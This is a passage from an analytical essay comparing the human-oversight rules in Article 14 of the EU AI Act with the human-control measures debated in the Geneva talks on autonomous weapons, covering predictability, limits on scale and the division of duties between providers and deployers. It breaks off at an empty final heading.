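Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, is older still. Koulu traces the idea of a human in the loop to work on aviation safety after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, a former lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, published a list of what people do better than machines, such as judging and improvising, and what machines do better, such as working quickly and computing. Fitts's list became the starting point for research on "function allocation", or deciding which tasks to automate. Almost the same term appears in the 2019 guidelines, under which any "allocation of functions" between people and AI should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". Human oversight therefore does have a military connection, but it comes through research on flying and air traffic control that long predates the debate about autonomous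 weapons.

Koulu complained in April 2020 that EU policy documents had kept Fitts's division of labour between people and machines and ignored later findings, especially that people are poor at supervising automated systems. The criticism applied to the White Paper's passage on oversight, which does not mention the problem. It was partly out of date a year later, when the Commission's proposal mentioned automation bias, a technical term from this research. Psychologists had studied the effect in airline pilots in the 1990s.

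The loop terms are the best example of shared vocabulary. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find an early example in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to the motors. Military, aviation and vehicle researchers later produced variations such as "human on the loop". The weapons debate and the Expert Group could therefore each have taken the terms from engineering. They gave "on the loop" different meanings, which is slight evidence against copying. Wilson and colleagues also point out that most decision software has no loop in Sheridan's sense. For example, someone who checks a ranking of job applicants is not steering a machine.

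The third older source is machinery law. EU law has long required emergency stops on most industrial machines, and the AI Act belongs to the same family of product rules. The European Commission's 2020 plan was to make checks on high-risk AI part of the assessments that many products already had to pass before sale. A stop button is a natural requirement in such a law. However, this link is inferred from the type of law and the wording, which is weaker evidence than a citation would be.

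The word "effectively" in Article 14 is weak evidence that the drafters had the weapons phrase "meaningful human control" in mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, but this is a convention among researchers. Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and conclude that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Power and knowledge correspond closely to two criteria in the weapons lists, the ability to intervene and operator understanding. Sterz and colleagues took their inspiration from theories of moral responsibility, which suggests that people can easily arrive at these requirements without copying them from the weapons debate.

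### The probable source of each part

| Part of Article 14 | Most probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a): understand and monitor the system | The Expert Group's draft and the White Paper, with human-factors research behind the monitoring | Strong for the wording, moderate for the research |
| 4(b): remain aware of automation bias | Human-factors research, especially in aviation | Strong |
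| 4(c): interpret the output | The Expert Group's work on explainable AI, with data protection as a parallel | Moderate |
| 4(d): decline to use the system, or override it | Human in command in the 2019 guidelines, with data protection behind it | Strong for the guidelines, moderate for data protection |
| 4(e): intervene or stop the system | The 2019 checklist and the White Paper, with machinery law behind them | Strong for the two documents, an inference for machinery law |
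| 5: two people confirm a biometric match | Unknown | Weak for every candidate |

Earlier versions of paragraph 4(a)'s wording concerned the information people should be given about a system. In the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's draft, information about a system's "capabilities and limitations" was meant to give customers and employees realistic expectations. The White Paper used the same words for information given to deployers. Knowing a system's capacities and limitations became part of human oversight only in the 2021 proposal. ICRAC had asked in 2014 for commanders to fully understand the target area, but that meant knowing a place and the people in it, whereas paragraph 4(a) concerns knowledge of a product.

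Paragraph 4(e), which provides for a stop button, is the part of Article 14 most likely to have been influenced by the weapons debate. ICRAC wanted a means of aborting an attack, the ethics group wanted users to be able to terminate a system, and the Commission told its experts to build on the ethics group's statement. This sequence of documents makes some influence possible. But almost anyone writing safety rules for a powerful machine would want a way to turn it off, so the stop button would probably be in the Act even if the Geneva talks had never taken place.

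The origin of the two-person rule is harder to guess. None of the main accounts of meaningful human control requires a second person. Armed forces use two-person rules for nuclear weapons, but banks also use them for large payments and forensic laboratories use them for fingerprint matches, so requiring two people does not by itself show where Article 14's rule came from. The White Paper promised a public debate about safeguards for remote biometric identification but did not propose a second check.

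Parallel development therefore explains most of Article 14 better than direct borrowing from the weapons debate does. The two fields also drew on some of the same ideas about engineering and moral responsibility, and the weapons debate influenced the Act indirectly at most.

### Survived, diluted and dropped

The two sets of rules can still be compared element by element, as long as the terms used for the results do not imply descent. Here, an element of control has "survived" if the Act makes the same demand with comparable force. It is "diluted" if the demand has less force, covers fewer cases or concerns something less important, and "dropped" if the Act has no counterpart.

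Suppose a weapons text required a person to approve every attack. That demand would survive in the Act if a person had to approve every decision of a high-risk system. It would be diluted in force if the provider only had to make approval possible, in scope if the rule covered only biometric systems, and in object if the person approved only the system's settings and not its decisions. It would be dropped if the Act had no rule on approval.

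"Force" here means how much a text demands, not whether a court can enforce it. If enforceability counted, the Act would rank higher in every comparison. Article 14 is compared with the weapons texts, not with the Commission's first proposal, so the change from "fully understand" to "properly understand" does not by itself count as dilution.

The dates are another reason for caution. The most detailed Geneva draft is from December 2025, a year and a half after the EU adopted the Act. Saying that an element of that draft "survives" in Article 14 can therefore mean only that both texts contain the same requirement, and the Act's drafters may never have considered an element that it "dropped".

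## Control by design, by context and in use: who must do what

People can control an autonomous machine when they design it, when they choose the conditions for its use, and while it is running. Engineers might program a weapon to recognise only tanks, planners might send it into a valley that civilians have left, and an operator might watch its video feed and call off an attack. Different people take these steps, sometimes years apart, so any rule on human control has to specify who must do what. The weapons texts and the AI Act assign these duties differently.

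### Where the scheme comes from

In a 2019 statement to the Geneva talks, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group, described human control as understanding the situation and having options to intervene, both in the design of a weapon and in its use. ICRAC, the group of academics behind the strict 2014 list, welcomed the distinction between "control-by-design" and "control-in-use", and added that ultimate responsibility for using force lies in the specific context of use.

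iPRAW illustrated the point with two defensive systems that both select and attack targets by themselves. One only shoots down incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at the place they came from. For the interceptor, good design and continued supervision could be enough. Before a system fires back, however, somebody has to find out what is at the source of the enemy fire, which might be the courtyard of a hospital, and make a legal judgement. The machine's function is the same in both cases, but design can do much less of the work when the system counterattacks.

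*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats context as one of three types of control, alongside control over the weapon and human supervision. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes this division as widely accepted. However, the ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards loosening the limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons and against what targets.

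The three types of control describe what people control, and Boulanin and colleagues plot them separately against the stages at which people can act: design, deployment and use. SIPRI's summary of the work is therefore slightly misleading when it treats control over the weapon as a matter of "the design of the weapon". A time limit on a weapon's operation, for example, involves several stages: engineers have to build in a timer, planners set it to half an hour for a particular mission, and an operator may switch the weapon off sooner.

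Boulanin and colleagues object that participants in the Geneva talks often give equal weight to every phase, from early research to the assessment after an attack. They argue that human involvement at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use, because only the users can judge a specific attack. The types of control can partly compensate for one another. For example, if a ship's crew faces more incoming missiles than it can assess, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to make up for the weak supervision. A workshop that tried out fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air found no combination that suited them all, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations call for all three types.

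### From developer to operator

In an army, these tasks fall to a chain of people, which Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* traces from developers through commanders to operators. Developers choose the training data, the machine-learning technique and how the interface presents information. A system trained on unrepresentative data may keep misidentifying targets, and commanders and operators cannot easily correct that. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, set its area, targets and duration, and see to training and maintenance. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end an engagement that is going wrong.

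Just Security argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone in the chain, because they work with an interface that others designed, within limits that others set, and sometimes at speeds they cannot match. Public debate nonetheless tends to treat the operator as the main safeguard. The argument fits the ship's crew in the example above, but it fits less well where an operator has a clear view and plenty of time.

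The legal reviewer's role falls between the developer's and the commander's. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (from which the campaign group Article 36 takes its name) requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues want reviewers to start early and help engineers translate legal requirements into technical ones. For example, if a review finds that a user must be able to supervise the weapon, the interface has to show the weapon's behaviour clearly enough for the user to intervene successfully. Trials with real users should then test whether the planned form of control works, while there is still time to change it.

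The September 2026 description is loosely worded. As Sari notes in EJIL: Talk!, states might therefore have to review sensors and other equipment that nobody would call a weapon, and it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

### How the Act divides the work

The Act splits the tasks between the provider and the deployer, which may be linked only by a contract. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, under point (a), or leave them for the deployer to carry out, under point (b). In both cases the provider must identify the measures before the sale.

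Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities and limitations and set out the oversight measures. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures.

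| Place of control | Who acts in the weapons scheme | Who acts under the AI Act | Gap in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers build in target limits, fail-safes and the interface; legal reviewers check them | The provider builds in measures: Article 14(3)(a) | Applies only where technically feasible |
| Context | Commanders and planners set the targets, area and duration, and keep civilians away | The provider identifies measures and explains them: Articles 14(3)(b) and 13. The deployer follows them: Article 26 | The deployer has no general duty to devise limits that the provider did not foresee |
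| Use | Operators supervise and intervene | The deployer assigns an overseer, whom the system must enable to act: Articles 26 and 14(4) | No express rule on how much time the overseer needs |

The gap in the middle row matters most. A commander plans for a particular place and day, while a provider writes its instructions before the sale, for customers it may never meet. The deployer then takes its oversight measures from those instructions. If a provider designs a ranking tool with large employers in mind, its instructions may assume a personnel department that a small firm does not have.

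The Act partly closes this gap. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. But this duty does not oblige the deployer to work out better controls in advance. Other laws may do so, and Article 26 does not affect them.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the deployer's cycle as nested inside the provider's. While the provider's product is in service, each deployer has its own cycle of setting the system up, running it and inspecting the results. A deployer that changes a threshold after reading last month's logs is also doing a small amount of design. Article 14(3) fits the provider's cycle better than the deployer's, because it sets the list of measures when the system is sold.

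### Design in the Act and in the weapons text

The Act begins with design, but the weapons text has moved away from it. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states had to take all the draft's prohibitions and measures into account "in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. It also called for human judgement and control across the life cycle. According to Human Rights Watch, the elements the Group adopted in September 2026 no longer refer to design and development.

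The deletion does not release any state from an existing duty. States that have joined the Protocol must still review weapons under Article 36 during their study and development. The loss could matter in future negotiations. Human Rights Watch considers the September elements a sufficient foundation for those negotiations.

Control in use depends on design. There is a case for concentrating on use, since the law of armed conflict mainly governs attacks, and Boulanin and colleagues also give use priority. But they call it the most basic requirement that designers let the user restrict the weapon's operation. A commander cannot limit a weapon to half an hour if it has no timer. Without a rule on design, the commander's only lawful choice may be not to use the weapon, and armies rarely buy expensive weapons without intending to use them.

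The Act therefore retains control by design and requires more of designers than the September elements do. It weakens control in use, because Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to act but leaves the conditions in which the overseer works largely to the deployer.

### A recruiter with two seconds per applicant

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for each vacancy. Its software ranks them and sends rejections to the lowest 300 overnight unless a recruiter intervenes. The provider supplied a button that returns an applicant to the shortlist. The company gives its recruiters ten minutes per vacancy to check rejections, or two seconds per rejected applicant, and nobody ever presses the button. Who would be in breach once the Act's duties apply?

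The company is the most likely to be in breach. If the instructions require a recruiter to read each application before a rejection goes out, the company has breached Article 26 by not following them. Its freedom to organise its own staff is no defence, because that freedom covers how it carries out the provider's measures, not whether it does so. If the instructions only explain where the button is, the case against the company is weaker and depends on its duty to give overseers the necessary support. A regulator could reasonably decide that two seconds is no support at all, but the company would reply that the Act sets no minimum.

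The provider can breach Article 14 even if the button works. The article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and employers who buy ranking software to save time can be expected to rush the checks. A provider that sold the tool with automatic rejection switched on, and gave no guidance on how long a proper check takes, may well be in breach too. It would have a much better defence if it had stated a realistic checking time and made the tool hold back rejections until someone had opened the file.

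The recruiter has breached neither article, because both place their duties on organisations. Rejected applicants might also have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, on the ground that the decision was effectively automated.

Baum and Laux explain why the company could change very little by making recruiters approve every rejection. In their terms, a person is a "gate" if the process needs their approval, and a "switch" if they can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. Mandatory approval turns the recruiter from a switch into a gate, but a recruiter with two seconds per file will approve everything. On their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so this recruiter is not an overseer either as a switch or as a gate.

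In the military version of the case, a weapon has a working abort button, but its operator has only two seconds per target. The commander chose that pace, and the commander's responsibility does not depend on the manufacturer's manual. The December 2025 draft asked states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The scheme of Boulanin and colleagues would also require tighter limits elsewhere when supervision is weak, such as fewer types of target or an area without civilians. The recruiting equivalent would be to let the software rank applicants but not reject them. Article 14(3) similarly requires measures commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the provider has to work out what that means before the sale.

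### Guidance and standards

Spain's supervisory agency for AI has published the more detailed guidance. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025), which grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing compliance, assigns each measure to the provider, the deployer or both. The provider supplies the interface that the deployer uses to monitor the system, and writes governance guides that the deployer adapts to its own structure and procedures. The provider also builds a test mode that produces deliberate errors, so that the deployer can check whether staff notice them.

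Under the guide, the deployer makes the most important choice, which is how much autonomy the system has in its business, and the provider must build the mechanisms for each level. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In its two examples, a doctor confirms each insulin dose that the software proposes and an official confirms each grant of social aid. AESIA advises against letting the system act first and having a person reverse the result afterwards, which it calls "human on the loop". This gives the term yet another meaning, since a military operator on the loop can stop an attack before it happens.

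AESIA's preference for validating every action makes sense where a mistake is hard to undo, as with insulin. For the recruiter, it would produce the empty approvals that Baum and Laux warn about unless the employer provided more time. The guide sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. It would help more to follow AESIA's advice that the system log both its proposed action and the person's final action. An inspector could then see that the company's recruiters had accepted thousands of rejections without changing one.

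The guide also expects the deployer to write down its requirements for the system and to run acceptance tests before use to check that they are met. That would partly make up for what the provider cannot foresee. But it works best for a public body that commissions its own software, because a small firm that buys a finished product has little chance to dictate requirements.

The European Commission's short summary of Article 14, also non-binding, mentions "built-in safeguards and deployer-implemented controls" without allocating particular tasks. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, instead divides human involvement by time into design, real-time monitoring and the stage after a decision. Review after the decision would work for rejected applicants, who can still be invited to an interview, but not for the victims of a mistaken attack.

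A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption applies to the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not to the deployer's duties under Article 26. A finished standard could therefore help the provider of the ranking tool show that its override function is adequate, but it would not determine how much time the employer must give its recruiters.

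## Limits on where, when and how widely a system may act

When an overseer has no time to check every decision, someone can still limit how many decisions the machine makes, and where and when. In the weapons debate, such limits are considered a form of human control in their own right. The AI Act imposes comparable limits on one police technology, but not on high-risk systems in general.

### How a limit can amount to control

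Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes attacks in which the planners do not fix the time and place of each use of force. These depend on when and where sensors detect something that matches a target profile, the stored pattern of what the weapon may hit. The commander can decide which vehicles the weapon could strike without knowing which one it will strike.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find air-defence radars in a square of countryside five kilometres across, for half an hour, with permission for two strikes. If the limits work, the worst outcome is two wrong strikes inside that square within that half hour, however badly the software performs. The area determines how much ground the commander needs to know about. The duration matters because that knowledge goes out of date, for instance when a farmer drives into the square. The target type affects what the weapon might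 mistake for a radar. The number of strikes limits how often it can repeat a mistake, which matters because software that mistakes one grain dryer for a radar will probably do the same with the next, whereas a soldier who destroys one by accident may realise it and stop.

An anti-personnel mine stays where soldiers put it, but without a time limit it can kill someone decades after the war. The ICRC cites mines as a precedent because states first restricted them and later moved to a full ban. It argues that the law should set specific conditions and limits for autonomous weapons too.

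Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) gives a legal reason for such limits: users must control the time, duration and location of any use so that they can apply the wider rules effectively. A commander cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage without some idea of where and when the harm might occur.

Context can also determine how much human control is required. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose if-then rules for this. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks. The "then" part sets how much human control the law requires, on a five-level scale that starts with a person who selects and engages every target. Such rules require closer supervision in riskier contexts, but they do not themselves restrict the context in which the weapon operates.

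### The wording of December 2025

In part III of its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asks states to restrict "the scale of the operation", which consists of "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that the weapon can undertake autonomously (paragraph 7B). Paragraph 7E adds "a defined perimeter" and restricts the weapon's use "to military objects".

A perimeter could be as small as a farmyard or as large as a province. But paragraph 2 of the same part prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A commander who sets no effective limits may therefore be prohibited from using the weapon.

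The term "military objects" is ambiguous. The term in humanitarian law is "military objectives", and an object can qualify as one by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, and a school becomes one by use if soldiers fire from it. The ICRC cites paragraph 7E as an earlier version of a restriction to objectives by nature, which is the narrower reading.

### The dispute of September 2026

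The July 2026 draft no longer contained that restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that a commander released while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships rarely change their function, so a commander's decision to attack them stays valid for longer.

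The restriction would not prevent every unlawful strike, since a system could still attack a tank whose crew had surrendered. It would also rule out some attacks that are now lawful, such as an autonomous strike on a bridge that enemy troops are using. The ICRC accepts this because it wants an instrument that adds to existing law, whereas Israel considers existing law sufficient.

A smaller but more practical dispute was over whether to limit the number of engagements. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement to the session, listed this limit among the restrictions in the draft. In den Bosch then left it out of his compromise text. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, and the ICRC said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request that morning. Norway conceded that the broader term "scale of operation"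 already covered the limit, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It called limiting engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

Israel wanted the list of limits introduced by "for example", or else items deleted or heavily qualified. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The best argument for leaving the number of engagements off the list comes from air defence, but it is weak and instead supports letting commanders choose the number. A ship facing 30 missiles cannot stop after ten interceptions to ask for permission, but the draft set no maximum, so the ship's commander could have chosen a number high enough for the threat. A weapon that searches for vehicles over several hours could usually wait for permission.

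The deletion probably stood. According to the United Nations transcript, when in den Bosch presented his revised draft on 3 September, he described the paragraph on these measures as essentially the language of the Group's 2023 report, with some clarification. The 2023 report mentions target types, duration, geographical scope and scale, but not the number of engagements or military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch does not mention that either limit was restored in its account of the adopted text. The text did keep a measure on mission parameters. Türkiye recorded its understanding that this measure still allows autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has authorised beforehand.

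Limits on targets also affect which weapons the rules cover. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, in den Bosch explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase in the official description of an autonomous weapon, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects targets within that category, the weapon still fits the description. This implies that a weapon sent to look for tanks in general fits the description, while one sent against a single identified column of tanks may not, because a limit that narrow amounts to choosing the target.

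### Context of use and intended purpose in the Act

A side event at the Geneva talks compared the AI Act with South Korea's AI law to examine how human judgment and control could work in practice (listed in UNODA 2026). In its treatment of context, Article 14 is closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules than to the Geneva draft. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the "context of use", so a system that assesses a million people may need more oversight than one that assesses a hundred. But Article 14 sets no maximum number of people, area or period of operation.

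The provider can set such limits through the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. A company could specify that its fraud-detection model is only for new housing-benefit claims in one region. The agency that buys the model would then have to keep to that limit, because Article 26(1) requires it to follow the instructions for use. If the company instead described the purpose as "detecting irregularities in social benefits", the agency would be free to run the model on every claimant in the country.

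Providers have a commercial reason to describe a system's intended purpose broadly, but doing so creates more work for them. Article 10 requires training and test data to suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system is meant to be used. A company with data from one city would struggle to justify selling its model for a whole country, but a company with good national data would not. The requirement therefore limits poorly tested uses without preventing wide use.

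Article 27 comes closer to the Geneva list. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how long and how often they intend to use the system and which groups of people it is likely to affect. These are nearly the same variables as in paragraph 7B, but public bodies only have to describe them, not limit them. For example, a benefits agency could meet this part of the requirement by accurately stating that it will run the system every month on everyone who receives benefits.

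### One station for one day

Article 5 of the AI Act contains the closest match to the limits in the weapons texts. It has applied since February 2025 and lists the practices that the Act forbids, including police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes, but only if their member state has first passed a law allowing it.

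Even then, the police may use the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", and must observe "temporal, geographic and personal limitations". A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, and may do so only if the use remains limited to what is strictly necessary in "the period of time as well as the geographic and personal scope". In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

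Suppose a judge allows the police to look for one murder suspect at one railway station for one day. About 100,000 people pass through, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 with the suspect's photograph. That produces about ten false matches, few enough for officers to examine each one properly before stopping anybody (Article 14(5) has its own rule on confirming matches). The same search at 20 such stations for a year would produce about 73,000 false matches. The software would be just as accurate, but the police would need many more staff to give each match the same attention.

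These limits are in some respects stronger than those in the December 2025 draft, because they are binding and someone outside the police must approve them. A commander sets the limits on a weapon without asking a judge. However, the personal limit applies only to whom the police are looking for, and the cameras still scan everyone in the station. Article 5 also has no equivalent to a limit on the number of engagements, such as a rule that the police must return to the judge after 50 false matches.

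The limits cover only live use of face recognition by police. If officers search recorded footage, Article 26(10) ties the search to a specific criminal offence and usually requires authorisation, but it does not mention limits on time or place. The police rule also does not cover a shopping centre that scans its customers' faces, although data protection law may forbid this. The Act therefore keeps limits on context for live police use, and they have greater force than those in the Geneva draft. Article 14 contains no such limits, so their scope within the Act as a whole is narrower.

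### A whole population every month

A benefits agency runs a fraud model every month on a million households. The model flags 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, and a caseworker decides whether to suspend payments. A proper review takes two hours, so the agency would need more than 250 full-time caseworkers. It has 30, so each flagged household gets less than 15 minutes.

Assuming the model's results feed into decisions to reduce or withdraw benefits, it is a high-risk system under Annex III. The Act does not state a limit on scale for such a system, though Article 14 arguably implies one, because nobody can effectively oversee a system that produces cases much faster than people can review them. Unlike at the station, no judge has to approve the period, the area or the group of people.

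Defenders of the Act could object that the weapons debate is a poor guide here. An attack is an exceptional event that people can confine to a place and time, while a public service is supposed to reach everyone entitled to it, every month. Checking for fraud in only one district would treat its residents unfairly. Mistakes in a public service are also easier to correct than mistakes in an attack, since an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped.

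This is a good argument against geographical limits on the service, but a weaker one against limits on the fraud model. The agency can pay benefits everywhere without running the model on everyone. It could run the model on a random sample of households nationwide, which would not single out one district. Repayment may also come too late for a family that has already lost its home.

The scale of the service also makes individual review impossible. If the model misclassifies backdated payments as hidden income, it will flag thousands of households for the same wrong reason in one night. Thirty caseworkers who each see a small share of the files may take weeks to notice the pattern.

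A limit on the number of engagements, which Norway argued for, suits this case better than limits on area or duration. The agency could let the model flag 500 households and then pause it until caseworkers had reviewed them and a manager had approved the next batch. Payments would continue throughout, and the error about backdated payments would affect at most 500 households before someone had a chance to catch it. Under Article 14(3), a provider could build in such a pause or tell the agency to adopt one, but the Act does not expressly require either.

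## Predictability

A pause for review after every 500 households limits the damage from a system's errors but does not help anyone foresee them. Foreseeing errors requires the system to be predictable, meaning that the people responsible for it can anticipate what it will do, and with what effects, in the conditions where they intend to use it.

Predictability is easy to confuse with accuracy, reliability and explainability. Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Reliability is how consistently the system performs its function. A system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular output, though they can often do so only afterwards.

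Predictability is different from reliability and explainability. A missile whose guidance always fails below freezing is unreliable in winter but quite predictable. Physics can explain why a die landed on four, though nobody could have foreseen it. A strong chess program beats almost every human opponent, yet its programmers cannot foresee its moves. Someone who bets on the program only has to foresee the result. Commanders are partly in the same position, because the law of armed conflict is mainly about the effects of an attack.

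### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose two image-recognition systems each classify the same 1,000 pictures of vehicles as military or civilian. System A makes 50 errors, all among the 100 pictures taken at night. System B makes 20 errors, scattered at random. System A is therefore 95 per cent accurate and System B 98 per cent. A person has time to check 100 pictures and recognises any error on seeing it.

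With System A, the person checks the night-time pictures and catches all 50 errors. With System B, every picture is equally likely to be wrong, so checking 100 pictures catches 2 errors on average (100 × 20 ÷ 1,000) and leaves 18. System A is less accurate but easier to control, and it has fewer errors left after the check. The person could also skip the check and use System A only in daylight.

All this depends on knowing about the night-time pictures. Without that knowledge, someone who checked 100 of System A's pictures at random would catch about 5 errors and leave 45, more than twice as many as System B makes with no checking. Software can therefore be predictable to the engineer who tested it but not to a user who was never told where it fails.

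### The legal reason for the rule

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Both requirements are necessary because a commander might foresee that a weapon will burn down a whole district but be unable to prevent it, or might confine a weapon to one district without knowing what it will strike there.

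No treaty on the law of armed conflict lists predictability as a separate requirement. But a delegate from Utrecht University told the Group on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that the existing rules presuppose it. The duties to take precautions and to avoid disproportionate harm both require commanders to foresee an attack's effects. The ICRC also connects predictability to the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

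Predictability does not require certainty. Gunners cannot say where the next shell will land, but they know from trials how widely shells scatter, so they can judge the danger to a house 200 metres from the target. System B's errors are also random, but they are more troubling because it could misidentify a vehicle anywhere in the area it searches, and that vehicle could be an ambulance.

The United States objected that existing prohibitions cover weapons with uncontrollable effects, so a new one would be unclear and duplicative. It also denied that humanitarian law contains any abstract requirement to understand a weapon. This second point has some merit, since the duties that Utrecht University cited apply to particular attacks. But that is also the best argument for a separate rule on predictability, because it is too late to build a predictable weapon once a commander is planning an attack.

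### How paragraph 39(c) disappeared

The December draft did not explicitly require predictability. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at an online meeting in January pointed out that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted unpredictable systems prohibited. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots called for restoring all these terms and explainability, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

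The terms came back in the draft report that UNODA lists under 7 July. Paragraph 39(c) required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August the ICRC listed the paragraph among the provisions that states must retain, and on 1 September Human Rights Watch asked states to preserve it.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the paragraph the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that people have to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use will be lawful, which they can do only if its behaviour is predictable. The weapon must also be reliable, because that determination means little unless the weapon consistently behaves as predicted. Traceability (keeping records from which someone can reconstruct what the system did) and explainability matter after the attack, when investigators have to establish what happened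 and who should answer for it. The ICRC called the four terms "bridging concepts" between the weapon and compliance with the law.

Part of the dispute was about whether to qualify the predictability requirement. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed removing "adequately" because it was ambiguous, and extending the requirement to the weapon's effects. Türkiye objected that the new wording, read literally, required a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan also asked for a qualifier, and Britain suggested "sufficiently".

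This was a fair objection to the drafting, and the paragraph's supporters accepted it. Pakistan said on 3 September that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Australia had already suggested, sensibly, that the weapon should be predictable enough to inform the human judgment on which its lawful use depends. The chair's revised draft from the morning of 3 September restored "adequately", but only before "reliable", and dropped explainability. Türkiye then asked for a similar qualifier before "predictable".

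Russia and India raised more fundamental objections. Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, although it offered to work on definitions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of humanitarian law and have no common interpretation. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four. Reliability, for instance, would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability would be the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use.

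The United States instead proposed that states test the weapon to assess its reliability. Its text did not mention predictability. In the invented example, such a test would favour System B, because it measures how often a system is right, not whether anyone can tell when it will be wrong.

According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said on the afternoon of 3 September that it would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c) but was still willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable". Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the paragraph, and most of them were open to some changes in its wording. The chair set it aside for further work. Human Rights Watch reports that the version the Group adopted does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

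Some related language remains. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting a week later that the adopted measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". He had introduced the word "can" on 3 September because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript for that morning. The requirement is close to predictability but weaker, because a commander can understand that System B makes random errors without knowing where they will occur.

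The prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit would preserve more of the substance of predictability. Utrecht University's delegate had cited it as one of the places where the draft already contained that substance, so the Group could drop the term and keep the idea. But the prohibition may not have survived as a separate paragraph. On 3 September the United States still had concerns about it, Russia wanted to add to it, and the chair also set it aside. The United Nations transcript shows that by the next day the numbers of the paragraphs on control measures and legal reviews had each dropped by one, so the Group had removed or merged an earlier paragraph, possibly this one.

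The general law of armed conflict still applies, and commanders still have to estimate the effects of each attack, but the Group gave up a requirement on the weapon itself. Ireland had wanted to retain the concepts so that later negotiators could carry them forward. When drafting resumes in March 2027, those negotiators will instead have to persuade every state to restore them.

### What the Act requires instead

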